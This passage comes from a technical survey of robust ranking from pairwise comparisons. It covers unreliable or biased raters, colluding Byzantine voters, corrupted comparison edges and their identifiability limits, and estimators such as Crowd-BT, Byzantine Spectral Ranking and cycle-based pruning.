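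Chen and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed much more by letting the program choose which rater to ask about which pair. It picks the combination with the highest expected information gain, with extra weight on what the answer would reveal about the rater. This method reached 67% accuracy after 1,400 answers, while random selection took 7,250. Their headline figure, 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the labels, corresponds to an accuracy of only about 62%, when guessing gives 50%.

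Later models change the assumption about what an unreliable rater does. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that a rater makes an honest judgement with probability q and otherwise picks at random. This is Crowd-BT with η = (1 + q)/2, which can't fall below ½. The restriction removes the mirror-image peak, but it also means the model can't use the answers of a rater who is reliably wrong. Each round of their fitting procedure weights every answer by the probability that it was an honest judgement. Unlike gradient-based fitting of Crowd-BT, the procedure guarantees that the fit never gets worse between rounds, though it may still stop short of the best solution.

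Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, argue that flipped answers are the wrong model for AI judges, which rarely answer backwards but vary widely in how small a quality difference they can detect. Their model therefore multiplies the score gap by a sensitivity a_k, so that judge k prefers i with probability σ(a_k(θ_i − θ_j)). Under the flipped-answer model, a rater with a reliability of 0.8 gets a fifth of even the easiest pairs wrong, while under the sensitivity model a judge with low sensitivity gets nearly all of them right. In simulations where judges differed in sensitivity, a plain Bradley–Terry fit became more misleading as data accumulated, because its confidence intervals shrank around biased scores. The choice is less clear for human crowds. A similar sensitivity model that Chen and colleagues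 tried on the reading data scored 68.6%, slightly below Crowd-BT.

### Raters who favour one side of the screen

A worker who always clicks on the left-hand item is right half the time, provided that the items appear on random sides. Crowd-BT then estimates a reliability near ½ and ignores the answers. It is harder to deal with someone who looks properly at easy pairs and clicks left when tired or unsure. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, model this by adding a bias b_k for each rater. If item i is on the left, the margin in its favour is

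Y = θ_i − θ_j + b_k + noise,

and b_k is zero for most raters. This is the sparse-error model behind Huber-LASSO with one term per rater instead of one per comparison, and the same algorithms fit it. The analyst still has to decide how many raters to flag. Xu and colleagues make this decision by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged raters who are in fact unbiased.

They adapt a technique called the knockoff filter, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015. For each rater's bias term, the filter creates a decoy variable that has the same correlations with the other variables but no effect on the answers. The analyst runs the L1 method on the real terms and the decoys together, gradually relaxing the penalty, and notes whether a rater's real term or its decoy becomes nonzero first, and how early. If the rater is unbiased, either is equally likely to come first.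 The number of decoys that win early therefore estimates how many unbiased raters have also won early. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the strict rule flags the longest list for which

(1 + decoys that won early) / (raters who won early) ≤ 0.1.

With 40 raters and three decoys past the cut-off, the ratio is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%, and the list passes. But this rule can never flag fewer than ten raters. A looser rule drops the 1 from the numerator, but it only guarantees that (false flags)/(total flags + 10) is at most 10% on average, which is a weak guarantee when the list is short.

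In simulations with 50 biased raters out of 150, the filter found at least 48 of them on average, and about 10% to 13% of its flags were false. On real data nobody knows who was biased, so the results are harder to judge. Xu and colleagues flagged 17 of 94 people who had compared the ages of faces in photographs. One had clicked left all 63 times, and another had clicked right 270 times out of 360. Refitting the scores with a bias term for each flagged rater brought the order of closely matched faces nearer to the order of their true ages. In an image-quality study, every flagged rater who had clicked on only one side had chosen the left button, which the platform selected by default.

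Counting left clicks would not have distinguished two people in part of Chen and colleagues' reading data, who each clicked left six times out of six. The filter flagged the one who agreed with the overall ranking on three of the six pairs and passed the one who agreed on five. It flagged only six of the 346 raters in that dataset, so the flags must have come from the looser rule. In a survey ranking universities, the filter flagged someone who had clicked once. A list of flagged raters with a low expected share of errors can be good enough for cleaning data, but it is poor grounds for refusing to pay a particular worker.

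AI judges have position bias too. *Who can we trust?* (2026) combines the verdicts of several AI judges, making each judge's probabilities symmetric between the two positions before fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

### Backward answers with no names attached

Crowd-BT and the knockoff filter both need to know who gave each answer. Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, study what is possible when an answer may come from either of two groups. A share η of answers comes from faithful raters, who follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the rest come from adversaries who follow its inverse. Then

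P(i beats j) = η w_i/(w_i + w_j) + (1 − η) w_j/(w_i + w_j).

The formula is the same as for Crowd-BT, but with one η for the whole crowd. On any one pair, this is equivalent to random flips at a rate of 1 − η, so an analyst who knows η can correct each observed win rate as for a known flip rate. Suh and colleagues feed the corrected rates into Rank Centrality and refine each item's weight by maximum likelihood.

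Their aim is to find the K best of n items. The difficulty depends on the gap at the boundary, Δ = (w_K − w_{K+1})/w_max, where w_max is the largest weight. They prove that the number of comparisons required is proportional to

n log n / ((2η − 1)² Δ²),

and that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. If 10% of answers come from adversaries, the task takes 1.6 times as many comparisons as with a fully faithful crowd. At 25% it takes four times as many, and at 40% it takes 25 times as many.

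If the unfaithful quarter guess, the factor is 1/η², or 1.8, so anonymous guessers do less harm than anonymous adversaries. When each answer is linked to a rater, guessers do more harm. Once Crowd-BT has enough answers to recognise a rater who always answers backwards, it can reverse that rater's answers and give them full weight, but it can only discard a guesser's.

When η is unknown, Suh and colleagues estimate it from answers to different pairs. A faithful rater tends to pick the stronger item in every pair and an adversary tends to pick the weaker one, so the answers that a rater gives are correlated. Let π₀ be the list of faithful answer probabilities for all the compared pairs, and π₁ the adversarial list. The average products of two and three answers are

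M₂ = η π₀⊗π₀ + (1 − η) π₁⊗π₁

M₃ = η π₀⊗π₀⊗π₀ + (1 − η) π₁⊗π₁⊗π₁,

where ⊗ means forming every product of one entry from each list. M₂ is a square table and M₃ is a cube of numbers, or tensor. In general, many different mixtures produce the same M₂, but M₂ and M₃ together determine η. Tensor decomposition is the method that separates the two parts of the mixture. The formulas assume that the answers in each product came from the same kind of rater, so the data must show which answers belong together, even if the raters' names are missing.

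This raises the number of comparisons the proof requires to the order of n log² n / ((2η − 1)⁴ Δ⁴). With 1,000 items, η = 0.75 and Δ = 0.4, that is about 170 times the requirement for known η, if the constants are equal. Nobody has shown that an increase this large is necessary, though Suh and colleagues suspect it is for any method that first estimates η and then plugs in the estimate.

Their simulations with a known η matched the predicted 1/(2η − 1)² curve almost perfectly. They did not simulate an unknown η because the method for that case needs too much storage. For their 1,000-item graphs, M₃ would have about 70 trillion entries.

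### Ranking without a formula for the raters

All these models specify how a rater's mistakes depend on the scores. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) assumes only that there is a true order and that every rater is more likely to be right than wrong about every pair. One rater may be right 55% of the time about a pair that another gets right 95% of the time. Raters may even do worse on items that are far apart than on close ones, which the Bradley–Terry model rules out.

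MASTER is a maximum-score estimator that chooses the ranking with the most agreements minus disagreements with the individual judgements. It ignores who made each comparison and needs only one answer per rater. With N comparisons, the expected share of wrongly ordered pairs shrinks roughly as n log n/(Nq²), where q is the smallest gap between any rater's chances of being right and wrong about a pair. MASTER produces an order without scores, so its output doesn't show whether first place was close.

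Finding the best ranking is NP-hard, so Zhang and Chen start from an approximate solution and test every rearrangement of three neighbouring items until none improves it. The guarantee holds if the result agrees with the data at least as well as the true ranking does, even if it isn't the best possible ranking. The result met this condition in over 95% of their simulations.

In one simulation with 500 items, raters were less accurate when comparing items from different halves of the ranking. Maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model put 5.4% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 0.3% for MASTER. When the Bradley–Terry model was correct, maximum likelihood did better, with an error rate of 1.75% compared with 3.0% for MASTER. If only the order matters, dropping the model therefore risks a small loss of accuracy to avoid a larger one.

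The two approaches ranked players differently when applied to professional tennis results from 2000 to 2018. The Bradley–Terry fit put Andy Roddick fifth, while MASTER put Lleyton Hewitt fifth. Zhang and Chen attribute Roddick's place largely to his five wins in nine matches against Novak Djokovic, whom both methods ranked first. MASTER counts each of those wins as one agreement or disagreement, no matter how strong the loser was. There is no true ranking to check either result against.

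Raters who answer backwards break Zhang and Chen's assumption, but a few of them do little damage as long as the correct answer keeps its majority on each pair. A coordinated group can overturn that majority. If honest raters choose the better item 60% of the time, just over a sixth of the crowd can reverse the result by always voting for the worse one.

### Why colluders defeat Rank Centrality

Colluders have an advantage because they can vote consistently, while honest raters are noisy. Suppose the items' weights are spread evenly between 1 and 100. On average, the stronger item in a random pair wins about 69% of honest votes. If 30% of raters always vote for the weaker item, the stronger item's share of all votes drops to 0.7 × 0.69, or just under half. Datar and colleagues simulated this with 200 items and found that when about 30% of raters colluded, the ranking from Rank Centrality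 had almost no correlation with the true one.

Extra votes don't remove this bias. If an item has four times the weight of its opponent, honest raters choose it 80% of the time. When 20% of raters collude against it, its vote share falls to 64%, and Rank Centrality estimates a weight ratio of about 1.8 instead of 4.

If colluders always voted this way, the analyst could try to correct for it, as Suh and colleagues do. Byzantine raters can change strategy to suit any fixed correction, so Datar and colleagues remove suspicious votes before they run Rank Centrality. Their algorithm, Byzantine Spectral Ranking, looks for groups of raters whose answers about an item differ too much from everyone else's. For each item i, it works as follows:

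1. Pick k raters at random and ask all of them to compare i with the same d opponents. Record 1 for a vote for i and 0 for a vote against.
2. Assign a plus or minus sign to each opponent and add up each rater's votes with those signs.
3. Find the median total and mark every rater whose total is further from it than a set distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all 2^d patterns of signs.
5. If any pattern marks more than a set number of raters, discard the votes that those raters cast on item i.

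Suppose that i is stronger than four of its eight opponents and weaker than the other four. A typical honest rater votes for i three times against the weak opponents and once against the strong ones. A colluder who always votes for the weaker item never votes for i against the weak opponents and does so all four times against the strong ones. Both give i four votes, so the total doesn't distinguish them. If votes for i against the strong opponents are subtracted instead of added, the honest rater's total is 3 − 1 = 2 and the colluder's is 0 − 4 = −4. The difference of six exceeds the limit of 1 + √8, or about 3.8, that Datar and colleagues' experiments used for a group of eight opponents.

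To avoid removal, colluders must therefore stay close to the median under every pattern, so they can't distort the vote shares much. A few raters may deviate further without triggering step 5, but they are too few to have much effect on the shares. The median is reliable as long as most of the k raters are honest.

The number of patterns doubles with each additional opponent. In the 200-item simulation, each item had about 106 opponents, which is far too many to handle together. A faster version divides the opponents into 14 groups of about eight, with at most 256 patterns per group, and its running time grows as n².

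### How much the filter guarantees

The guarantee holds for any fixed share of Byzantine raters below one half, if the number of votes per pair is at least a multiple of log n that grows as the share approaches one half. With high probability, the relative error of the fast version is then at most

480 b^{5/2} max( log n / k, √(log log n / log n) ),

where b is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest and k is the number of votes per pair. This goes to zero as n and k grow, but absurdly slowly. Even if all the weights are equal, the bound doesn't fall below 1 until n has about 1.5 million digits. Datar and colleagues themselves calculate that, with the thresholds from the proof, the filter behaves exactly like Rank Centrality unless there are more than 10²¹ items. The theorem shows that a method of this kind can work against any strategy in principle, and gives no useful error bound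 for a real dataset.

The limit of one half, however, applies to any algorithm. Suppose that half the raters vote according to one set of weights and half according to another. The votes would look identical whichever half was honest. Datar and colleagues use this to prove that once F ≥ K/2, no algorithm can succeed for all weights with a probability above one half. Crowd-BT has the same difficulty with its mirror-image peaks. Gold pairs can resolve it there, but they help much less against colluders, who can correctly answer any gold pair they recognise and lie about the rest.

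Datar and colleagues loosened the thresholds for their experiments. With 200 items and 100 votes per pair, they tested four strategies for the colluders, including always voting for the weaker item and voting according to an arbitrary order fixed in advance. The arbitrary order did the most damage to the filtered method, but that method's error was still about half that of Rank Centrality at every share of colluders they tested. The proven guarantee no longer applies with the looser thresholds, and an adversary who knew them might do more damage than any of the four strategies.

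Datar and colleagues also used rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, and replaced some of the people with simulated colluders. The filter had a lower error than Rank Centrality for most strategies and shares of colluders. The test slightly favoured Rank Centrality, because they had used it on the clean data to define the true weights. They chose complete rankings because few real datasets record who cast each vote, and even fewer have many people answering the same set of questions about one item.

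### What the analyst has to collect

The methods differ most in what they require of the data, and an analyst usually has to plan for this before the first vote.

| Method | Who answered? | Answers required | Assumption about the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-BT | Must be known | Many per rater, but one per pair is enough | Better than guessing on average, or gold pairs available |
| Knockoff filter for position bias | Must be known, with the side each item was on | At least twice as many as there are raters, plus one per item | Most raters have no position bias |
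| Adversarial Bradley–Terry, η known | Not needed | Enough per item to average out the noise | More than half of answers are faithful |
| Adversarial Bradley–Terry, η unknown | Answers must be grouped by rater | Many more, spread over many pairs | More than half of answers are faithful |
| MASTER | Not needed | One per rater is enough | Every rater is right more often than wrong on every pair |
| Byzantine Spectral Ranking | Must be known | Many raters answering the same questions about each item | More than half of raters are honest |

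Byzantine Spectral Ranking is the only one of these methods that allows for arbitrary collusion, and the hardest to fit to existing data. Unlike methods that treat a whole edge as corrupted, it can use pairs that have both honest and Byzantine votes, which are common. If 10% of raters are Byzantine and each pair gets 20 votes, only 12% of pairs have no Byzantine votes.

All the methods also assume that honest raters agree on one underlying order, so they cannot distinguish an honest minority with the opposite taste from a group answering backwards.

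## Corrupted comparisons that leave no trace: the limits of recovery

A group that answers backwards can look like an honest minority because its answers fit a coherent set of weights. Agarwal and colleagues work out how far an adversary can exploit this and which corruptions no method could undo. Their adversary knows the true weights and all the honest data before it adds, deletes or alters edges. Each honest edge records the results of L comparisons. To separate the effect of corruption from sampling noise, they first let L go to infinity, so that every honest edge gives the exact win probability.

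### Five items and three false edges

Their example has five items with weights (7, 14, 14, 14, 21)/70. Raters have compared seven of the ten pairs. The adversary wants to promote items 1 and 2, so it changes only the three edges that join them to the other items.

| Edge | True win rate of the first item | Reported win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1–3 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 1–4 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
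| 2–4 | 1/2 | 7/9 |
| 3–4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3–5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 4–5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The reported rates fit the weights (14, 28, 8, 8, 12)/70 perfectly. Item 1 has moved from last of the five to second, and item 5 from first to third. The rates contain no contradictions, so HodgeRank would find no cyclic residuals, and no other consistency check would detect a problem.

The adversary multiplied the odds on each of the three edges by 3.5, which is equivalent to adding log 3.5, or about 1.25, to the scores of items 1 and 2. Score gaps within each group stay the same, so the new weights fit the uncorrupted edges there as well as the old ones do. The adversary could have chosen any other group of items and any other constant.

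### An honest majority across every cut

A cut splits the items into two groups, and an edge crosses the cut if it has one end in each group. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with exact win rates, the true weights are identifiable if and only if honest edges outnumber corrupted ones across every cut.

A majority is enough because two different sets of weights can't both match more than half of the edges across every cut. To prove this, we group the items into classes, with two items in the same class exactly when both sets give the same ratio between them. There are at least two classes, because the sets differ. The edges leaving any one class form a cut, and each joins two items whose ratio differs between the sets, so its win rate can match at most one set. The two sets therefore can't both match a majority of the edges across this cut.

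The other direction generalises the five-item example. If at least half of the edges across some cut are corrupted, the adversary can set them all to the rates that would hold if every score on one side were higher by the same constant. The corrupted edges then match the false scores, the uncorrupted edges across the cut match the true ones, and the remaining edges match both. The false scores therefore fit the data as well as the true ones when exactly half of the cut is corrupted, and better when more than half is.

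This half of the theorem is about the worst case. If an adversary puts unrelated rates on the corrupted edges, no single alternative gets much support, and an analyst might still find the truth from a minority of honest edges. But real manipulation is often coordinated in the way the worst case requires, since a manipulator may well want to promote a group of products against all its rivals.

An analyst can't check the condition directly, because nobody has labelled the corrupted edges, but can calculate how few corrupted edges could break it. That number is half the edges in the graph's smallest cut, rounded up, and standard algorithms find this cut quickly. In the five-item example, item 5 has only two opponents, so one corrupted edge would have made its place impossible to determine. Agarwal and colleagues looked at two real datasets from earlier ranking papers, GIF and YouTube, and found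 cuts in both where corrupting a single edge breaks the condition.

Having many opponents per item does not fix this. Suppose 100 items form two groups of 50, raters have compared every pair within each group, and each item also has one opponent in the other group. The graph has 2,500 edges, but only 50 of them join the groups. An adversary who changes 25 of those 50 can make the relative standing of the two groups unidentifiable. This changes 1% of all edges and at most one of each item's 50 comparisons, so the per-item corruption rate γ is only 2%.

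### Why the limit for random graphs is one quarter

Random comparison graphs have no such bottlenecks. If each pair of n items is compared with probability p, an item has about np opponents, and a group of s items has about s(n − s)p edges to the rest. Agarwal and colleagues show that every cut is close to this expected size when np is a large enough multiple of log n. The condition on cuts then reduces to a limit on γ.

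If the smaller side of a cut has s items, then s is at most n/2, so at least snp/2 edges cross the cut, give or take a small percentage. The adversary can corrupt at most γnp edges at each of the s items, or γsnp in total. This is less than half of snp/2 whenever γ is below 1/4, so most of the edges across every cut are uncorrupted.

When the adversary can corrupt more than 1/4 of each item's edges, it splits the items into two equal groups at random. About half of each item's edges then connect it to the other group, so corrupting just over half of those means corrupting just over a quarter of the item's edges. The adversary chooses which ones to corrupt at random, which spreads the damage evenly over the items in the other group. The 1/4 limit is half the limit for Byzantine raters, because an adversary who controls edges can leave those within each group alone and corrupt only those between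 the groups.

The critical attack moves half of the items at once because this balanced cut can be overturned at the smallest γ. Promoting a single item requires corrupting half of its edges, and promoting a tenth of the items requires corrupting 45% of theirs, since only 90% of their edges lead outside the group. However, the balanced cut requires by far the most corrupted edges in total, a quarter of the whole graph, while overturning one item requires only a fraction 1/n. The one-quarter threshold is therefore reassuring only if something prevents the corruption from concentrating on a few items.

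Below the threshold, a proposed answer is easy to verify. If γ = 1/4 − ε for some ε > 0, only the true weights match at least a 3/4 + ε fraction of the edges at every item. Matching a simple majority at each item would not be enough, because the false weights in the balanced attack match three-quarters of each item's edges. Half of the item's edges lie within its group, and another quarter are the corrupted edges across the cut.

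### Tracing false edges through cycles

Agarwal and colleagues look for corrupted edges by checking cycles. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that item i beats item j are w_i/w_j, so the odds around any cycle multiply to 1. If they don't, at least one edge in the cycle is corrupted.

Suppose the adversary had changed only edge 1–3 in the five-item example, from 1/3 to 7/11. The odds around the triangle 1–3–4–1 would then be 7/4, 1 and 2, and their product would be 3.5 instead of the 1 that consistent comparisons give. Of the graph's six cycles, the four that use edge 1–3 would be inconsistent, and the other two would still multiply to 1. Edge 1–3 is the only edge that all four inconsistent cycles share, so it would be the obvious one to suspect.

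In larger graphs, many edges may be false and the inconsistent cycles overlap in complicated ways. The algorithm therefore gives every edge a suspicion x(e) between 0 and 1, and proceeds as follows:

1. List every cycle of at most 4 + log n/log(np) edges whose odds multiply to something further from 1 than sampling noise could explain.
2. Choose the suspicions with the smallest total, subject to two constraints. The suspicions in each inconsistent cycle must add up to at least 1, and those on any one item's edges must add up to at most log(np)/(125 log n) times the number of its edges.
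3. Delete every edge whose suspicion is at least log(np)/(5 log n).
4. Estimate the weights from the remaining edges with accelerated spectral ranking, a variant of Rank Centrality. At each item the walker uses that item's own number of opponents instead of the largest number in the graph, and a final division by the number of opponents corrects for this.

Step 2 is a linear program (the total and the constraints are sums of the unknowns), so standard software can solve it. In the small example, if we ignore the limit on each item, the only solution assigns a suspicion of 1 to edge 1–3 and 0 to every other edge.

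We can prove by contradiction that pruning removes every seriously false edge. Suppose one survives. If a short path of surviving honest edges joins its two ends, the edge and the path form an inconsistent cycle, and step 2 requires the suspicions in that cycle to total at least 1. But every surviving edge has a suspicion below the deletion threshold, which is low enough that a cycle of the permitted length can't reach that total. For example, with 1,000 items and 100 opponents each, cycles have at most five edges and the threshold is 0.133, so the total is below 0.67.

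The argument fails if no such path is left. Pruning can delete honest edges, but step 2 limits it to at most 4% of any item's edges. The adversary corrupts at most another 0.8%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a random graph can lose any 5% of each item's edges and still have a short path between every pair of items.

### How much corruption the algorithm tolerates

This proof needs the per-item corruption rate to satisfy

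γ ≤ log(np)/(125 log n).

The right-hand side can't exceed 1/125, or 0.8%, even if raters compare every pair. The identifiability threshold is 25%, at least 31 times as high. The formula gives the following limits for 1,000 items.

| Opponents per item | Tolerated γ | Whole edges per item this allows | Edges per item at one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35% | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.53% | 0 | 25 |
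| 500 | 0.72% | 3 | 125 |
| 999 | 0.80% | 7 | about 250 |

An item needs about 170 opponents before the limit allows even one false edge. If the number of items grows while the number of opponents per item stays fixed, the tolerated rate falls. With a million items and 100 opponents per item, the tolerated rate is 0.27%.

When the condition holds, the total error in the estimated weights is at most c b² log b √(log n/L), where b bounds the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest and c is a constant. Up to constants, this bound shrinks with L as fast as the guarantees for uncorrupted data. Given how much the adversary knows, it is surprising that corruption within the limit does not increase the order of the error.

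The published proof guarantees a positive probability of success only when there are more than about 100,000 items. The algorithm can also miss small corruptions, because it can't distinguish them from sampling noise. Suppose there are 1,000 items with 100 opponents each, and the largest weight is ten times the smallest. The theory then guarantees that pruning removes a win rate that is wrong by 0.1 only if raters have compared each pair about 40 million times. The bound on the running time grows with the sixth power of the number of opponents per item, so doubling that number multiplies the bound by 64.

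### Experiments with a single corrupted cut

In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues attacked small graphs with a version of the five-item trick. They gave 50 items random weights and drew random graphs in which each item had about eight opponents. Then they chose half of the items at random and corrupted some of the edges between that half and the rest. They computed the false win rates from weights that gave the chosen half only 2% of the total, so the adversary was demoting 25 items at once. They raised γ from 5% to 25% in steps of 2.5 points and averaged the error over 50 trials at each step. They used two versions of the data, one with exact win rates and one with each rate estimated from about 1,565 simulated comparisons.

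As γ increased, errors rose steadily for two standard methods, accelerated spectral ranking on the unpruned data and maximum likelihood. The pruning algorithm's error stayed flat until γ was large, when a few corrupted edges began to get past the filter.

They also tested the methods on two datasets of complete rankings, Sushi with 16 items and Irish with 12. Because complete rankings give a win rate for every pair, they could draw their own random graphs and avoid the bottlenecks in the GIF and YouTube data. They kept each pair with probability 0.3, added false edges across a random split, and treated the fit to the clean data as the truth. Pruning again gave estimates close to those from uncorrupted data, while the standard methods had large errors even at low corruption rates. Results were similar on simulated and real data when the adversary invented a set of weights and added edges at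 random to match them.

The filter clearly tolerates more corruption than the theorem guarantees. For the 50-item graphs, the formula gives a limit of 0.4%, and the lowest rate in the experiments was twelve times that. But the experiments must have used a looser limit in step 2 than the theorem specifies, and the proof does not cover that change. With eight opponents per item, the specified limit would hold the suspicion on each item's edges to about 0.03, so no inconsistent cycle could reach a total of 1. The attacks were also simple, with a random split and random edges. An adversary that designed its attack around the filter might do better, and one that looked for the smallest cut in such a sparse graph certainly would.

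### Absolute residuals close the gap

Agarwal and colleagues leave two questions open. One is whether an efficient algorithm can tolerate more corruption on sparse random graphs. The other is whether one can recover the weights on every graph that meets the majority condition. The matrix-splitting method of Nguyen and colleagues does not settle either, since its proven limit is lower still. (It does have one attractive property. With exact win rates, every pair that it flags really is corrupted.)

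For exact win rates, a much older idea answers both questions. Convert each reported rate to log-odds Y_e, where e is the edge between items i and j, and choose the scores that minimise

Σ_e |Y_e − (θ_i − θ_j)|.

This is HodgeRank with absolute residuals in place of squared ones, or Huber-LASSO in the limit as λ goes to zero. It is also a linear program, but it doesn't require listing cycles. With the other scores held fixed, least squares sets an item's score to the mean of the values implied by its edges, while minimizing absolute residuals sets it to the median, which a minority of extreme values can't move far.

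If honest edges have a majority across every cut, this fit returns the true scores exactly. To see why, suppose we change each item's score from its true value by some amount h_i. The residual of an honest edge rises from zero to |h_i − h_j|, while the residual of a corrupted edge can shrink by at most |h_i − h_j|. The sum of residuals therefore rises by at least the total of |h_i − h_j| over the honest edges minus the same total over the corrupted ones.

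We can compare these totals by sliding a threshold t from the lowest h to the highest. The items with h above t form one side of a cut, and edge i–j crosses that cut over an interval of t of length |h_i − h_j|. At every t, more honest edges than corrupted ones cross the cut, so the honest total is larger. Any move away from the true scores therefore makes the fit worse, unless it shifts all of them equally. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) slices score differences into cuts in the same way, but to analyse maximum likelihood on honest data.

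With a finite number of comparisons, the same argument limits the average error. In a large random graph with γ below 1/4, the error in the fitted gap, averaged over all pairs of items, is at most roughly

(average noise on an honest edge) / (1/4 − γ).

At γ = 0.15, the average error is at most ten times the noise, and the noise shrinks as raters compare each pair more often. So the 0.8% ceiling comes from counting short cycles, and an efficient method can work up to one quarter. This guarantee only limits the average error, so the errors in a few items' scores can still be large.

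### An adversary who tells no lies

Some manipulation involves no false results. A semi-random adversary, such as the one Yang and colleagues study, only adds truthful comparisons to a random graph. These additions need not be malicious. In *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, Lee, Makur and Singh (2026) give the example of a database that first covers one set of items and later a larger set. The older items end up with more comparisons among themselves, so the data are no longer evenly spread.

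Adding honest comparisons can weaken a random-walk method such as Rank Centrality. Suppose that 100 equally good items form two groups of 50, and that each item has ten opponents in its own group and ten in the other. The walker moves from one group to the other on 25% of its steps. Adding every missing comparison within the groups gives each item 49 opponents in its own group but still only ten in the other. The walker then changes groups on 8.5% of its steps, so it takes about three times as long to cross.

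The spectral gap measures how quickly the random walk's position stops depending on where it started. It is one minus the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of transition probabilities. The standard bound on the error of Rank Centrality is proportional to the noise in the win rates divided by this gap. A smaller gap therefore weakens the guarantee, even if the estimate itself doesn't get worse.

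Maximum likelihood doesn't use a random walk, but its sharpest guarantees require edges that are evenly spread and independent, and an adversary who has seen the graph can destroy these properties. An earlier analysis covers all graphs, but when Yang and colleagues applied it to sparse random graphs, it required up to n times as many comparisons as necessary.

### Restoring balance with weights

Yang and colleagues undo the adversary's work by giving each edge a weight between 0 and 1 in the likelihood. They limit the total weight at any item to 2np and, subject to that, try to make the weighted graph as well connected as possible. Their measure of connection is the spectral gap of the graph Laplacian, which is the smallest value of

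Σ_edges weight × (h_i − h_j)² / Σ_i h_i²

over all h that sum to zero and aren't all zero. It is small when some group of items has little weight joining it to the rest.

A good set of weights must exist, because putting 1 on every original edge and 0 on every added one recovers the random graph, whose gap is at least np/2 with high probability. Any weights with a comparable gap will do, so the analyst doesn't need to know which edges are original. Yang and colleagues find such weights by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices, in time nearly proportional to the number of edges. In the example with two groups, np is 20 and the weights at each item can total at most 40. Each item's ten edges to the other group keep their full weight, so the 49 edges within its own group share at most 30.

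The weights depend only on the graph, not on who won, so choosing them can't favour an item. The analyst needs p, or a reasonable guess at it, to set the limit.

With these weights, the largest error in any score is at most a constant times

κ √(log n/(npL)),

where κ is the ratio of the largest weight w_i to the smallest and L is again the number of comparisons per edge. This is the same rate as for a purely random graph. The proof requires npL to be at least a multiple of κ⁴(log n)³, so identifying the best K items may take up to (log n)² times as many comparisons as the theoretical minimum. That extra factor disappears when the scores on either side of the boundary are close, because the task then needs a lot of data anyway.

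### Whether maximum likelihood needs the weights

Yang and colleagues did not know if their weights were necessary. They gave an example of a badly unbalanced graph on which ordinary maximum likelihood still works. Han and colleagues have now largely settled the matter in favour of the ordinary method. If each pair is compared with its own probability, and the smallest of these is p_min, they prove that the largest error in any fitted gap is at most of order

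√(log n/(n p_min)) + (log n)²/(n p_min),

provided that the true scores stay within a fixed range. The error goes to zero once n p_min grows faster than (log n)², however uneven the other probabilities are.

Their proof uses the Laplacian gap, with every edge counted at full weight. Adding an edge can't lower this gap, because it adds a nonnegative term to the numerator of the formula above and leaves the denominator unchanged. The walker's gap can fall because extra opponents change the probabilities of all its moves. Han and colleagues prove their main theorem for a fixed graph, so it also covers an adversary who sees the random graph before adding to it. With L comparisons on every edge, the first term of their bound is larger when npL exceeds a multiple of (log n)³, which Yang and colleagues already require. For scores in a fixed range, ordinary maximum likelihood therefore achieves the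 rate that the weights were designed to restore.

Uneven comparison graphs can still bias maximum likelihood estimates. Han and colleagues analyse a design in which two items, with weights of 2 and 1/2, each meet all n − 2 others L times. The others have weights of 1, and no other pairs meet. Maximum likelihood overestimates the gap between the two items by about 3/(4L), no matter how many opponents they share. With 10,000 opponents and L = 100, the bias is 0.0075 and the standard error is 0.003, so an ordinary confidence interval would usually miss the true gap.

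### Weights for spectral ranking

The case for weighting is stronger for Rank Centrality. Lee and colleagues study a somewhat weaker adversary, who can raise the probability of comparing any pair above p but doesn't see the resulting graph. They prove that the unweighted method keeps its usual error rate as long as the random walk's spectral gap stays above a fixed level and the comparison probabilities don't vary too much. The result covers graphs with a fixed number of equal-sized communities, if comparisons within a community are at most a constant factor more likely than comparisons between communities.

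When the gap does shrink, they multiply the walker's transition probabilities by the weights of Yang and colleagues. With exact win rates, this doesn't change where the walker spends its time in the long run, so the method still aims at the right answer. The proven relative error is at most of order

√(log n/(npL)) + √(n log n/((np)³L)).

The second term is √n/(np) times the first. It is no larger than the first if each item has at least about √n opponents, or 100 opponents for 10,000 items. With 20 opponents per item, it is five times the first. Lee and colleagues suspect that a better proof could improve the bound for sparse graphs.

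They ran two simulations with 30 to 135 items, taking the median of 25 runs at each size. In the first, the items formed three equal blocks. Raters compared all the pairs within the first block and between the first and second blocks, none between the first and third, and a small random share of the rest. At 135 items, each item in the first block was compared with 89 others, and each item in the third with six or seven. As the number of items grew, the unweighted gap fell towards zero while the weighted gap held steady. Weighting also reduced the error, and did so more for larger graphs. The second simulation used ordinary random graphs. Weighting increased the gap there too but did not improve accuracy, so a larger gap is not a useful goal in itself.

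This weighting does not protect against false comparisons. The weights depend only on the graph, so an edge joining two groups with few links between them keeps a high weight whether its result is true or false. Adding honest comparisons can even make an attack harder to notice. In the earlier example of two dense groups joined by 50 edges, most of the honest comparisons are within the groups. Adding more items and comparisons there would lower the overall corruption rate further, but 25 false edges between the groups would still be enough to hide which group is better.

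## Trimmed likelihood and divergence-based estimators for Bradley–Terry scores

When honest and false votes fall on the same pairs, removing whole edges discards honest votes too, so the analyst needs an estimator that can discount individual votes. Statisticians have developed many such estimators for logistic regression, and the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression. Fang and colleagues note that the input for a comparison between i and j is a vector with 1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and that the coefficients are the scores. Any robust method for logistic regression can therefore estimate Bradley–Terry scores, although its guarantees may not carry over.

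### Keeping the most probable comparisons

Trimmed likelihood assumes that at most a fraction ε of the N comparisons is false, and looks for the (1 − ε)N comparisons that the model can fit best. It minimises

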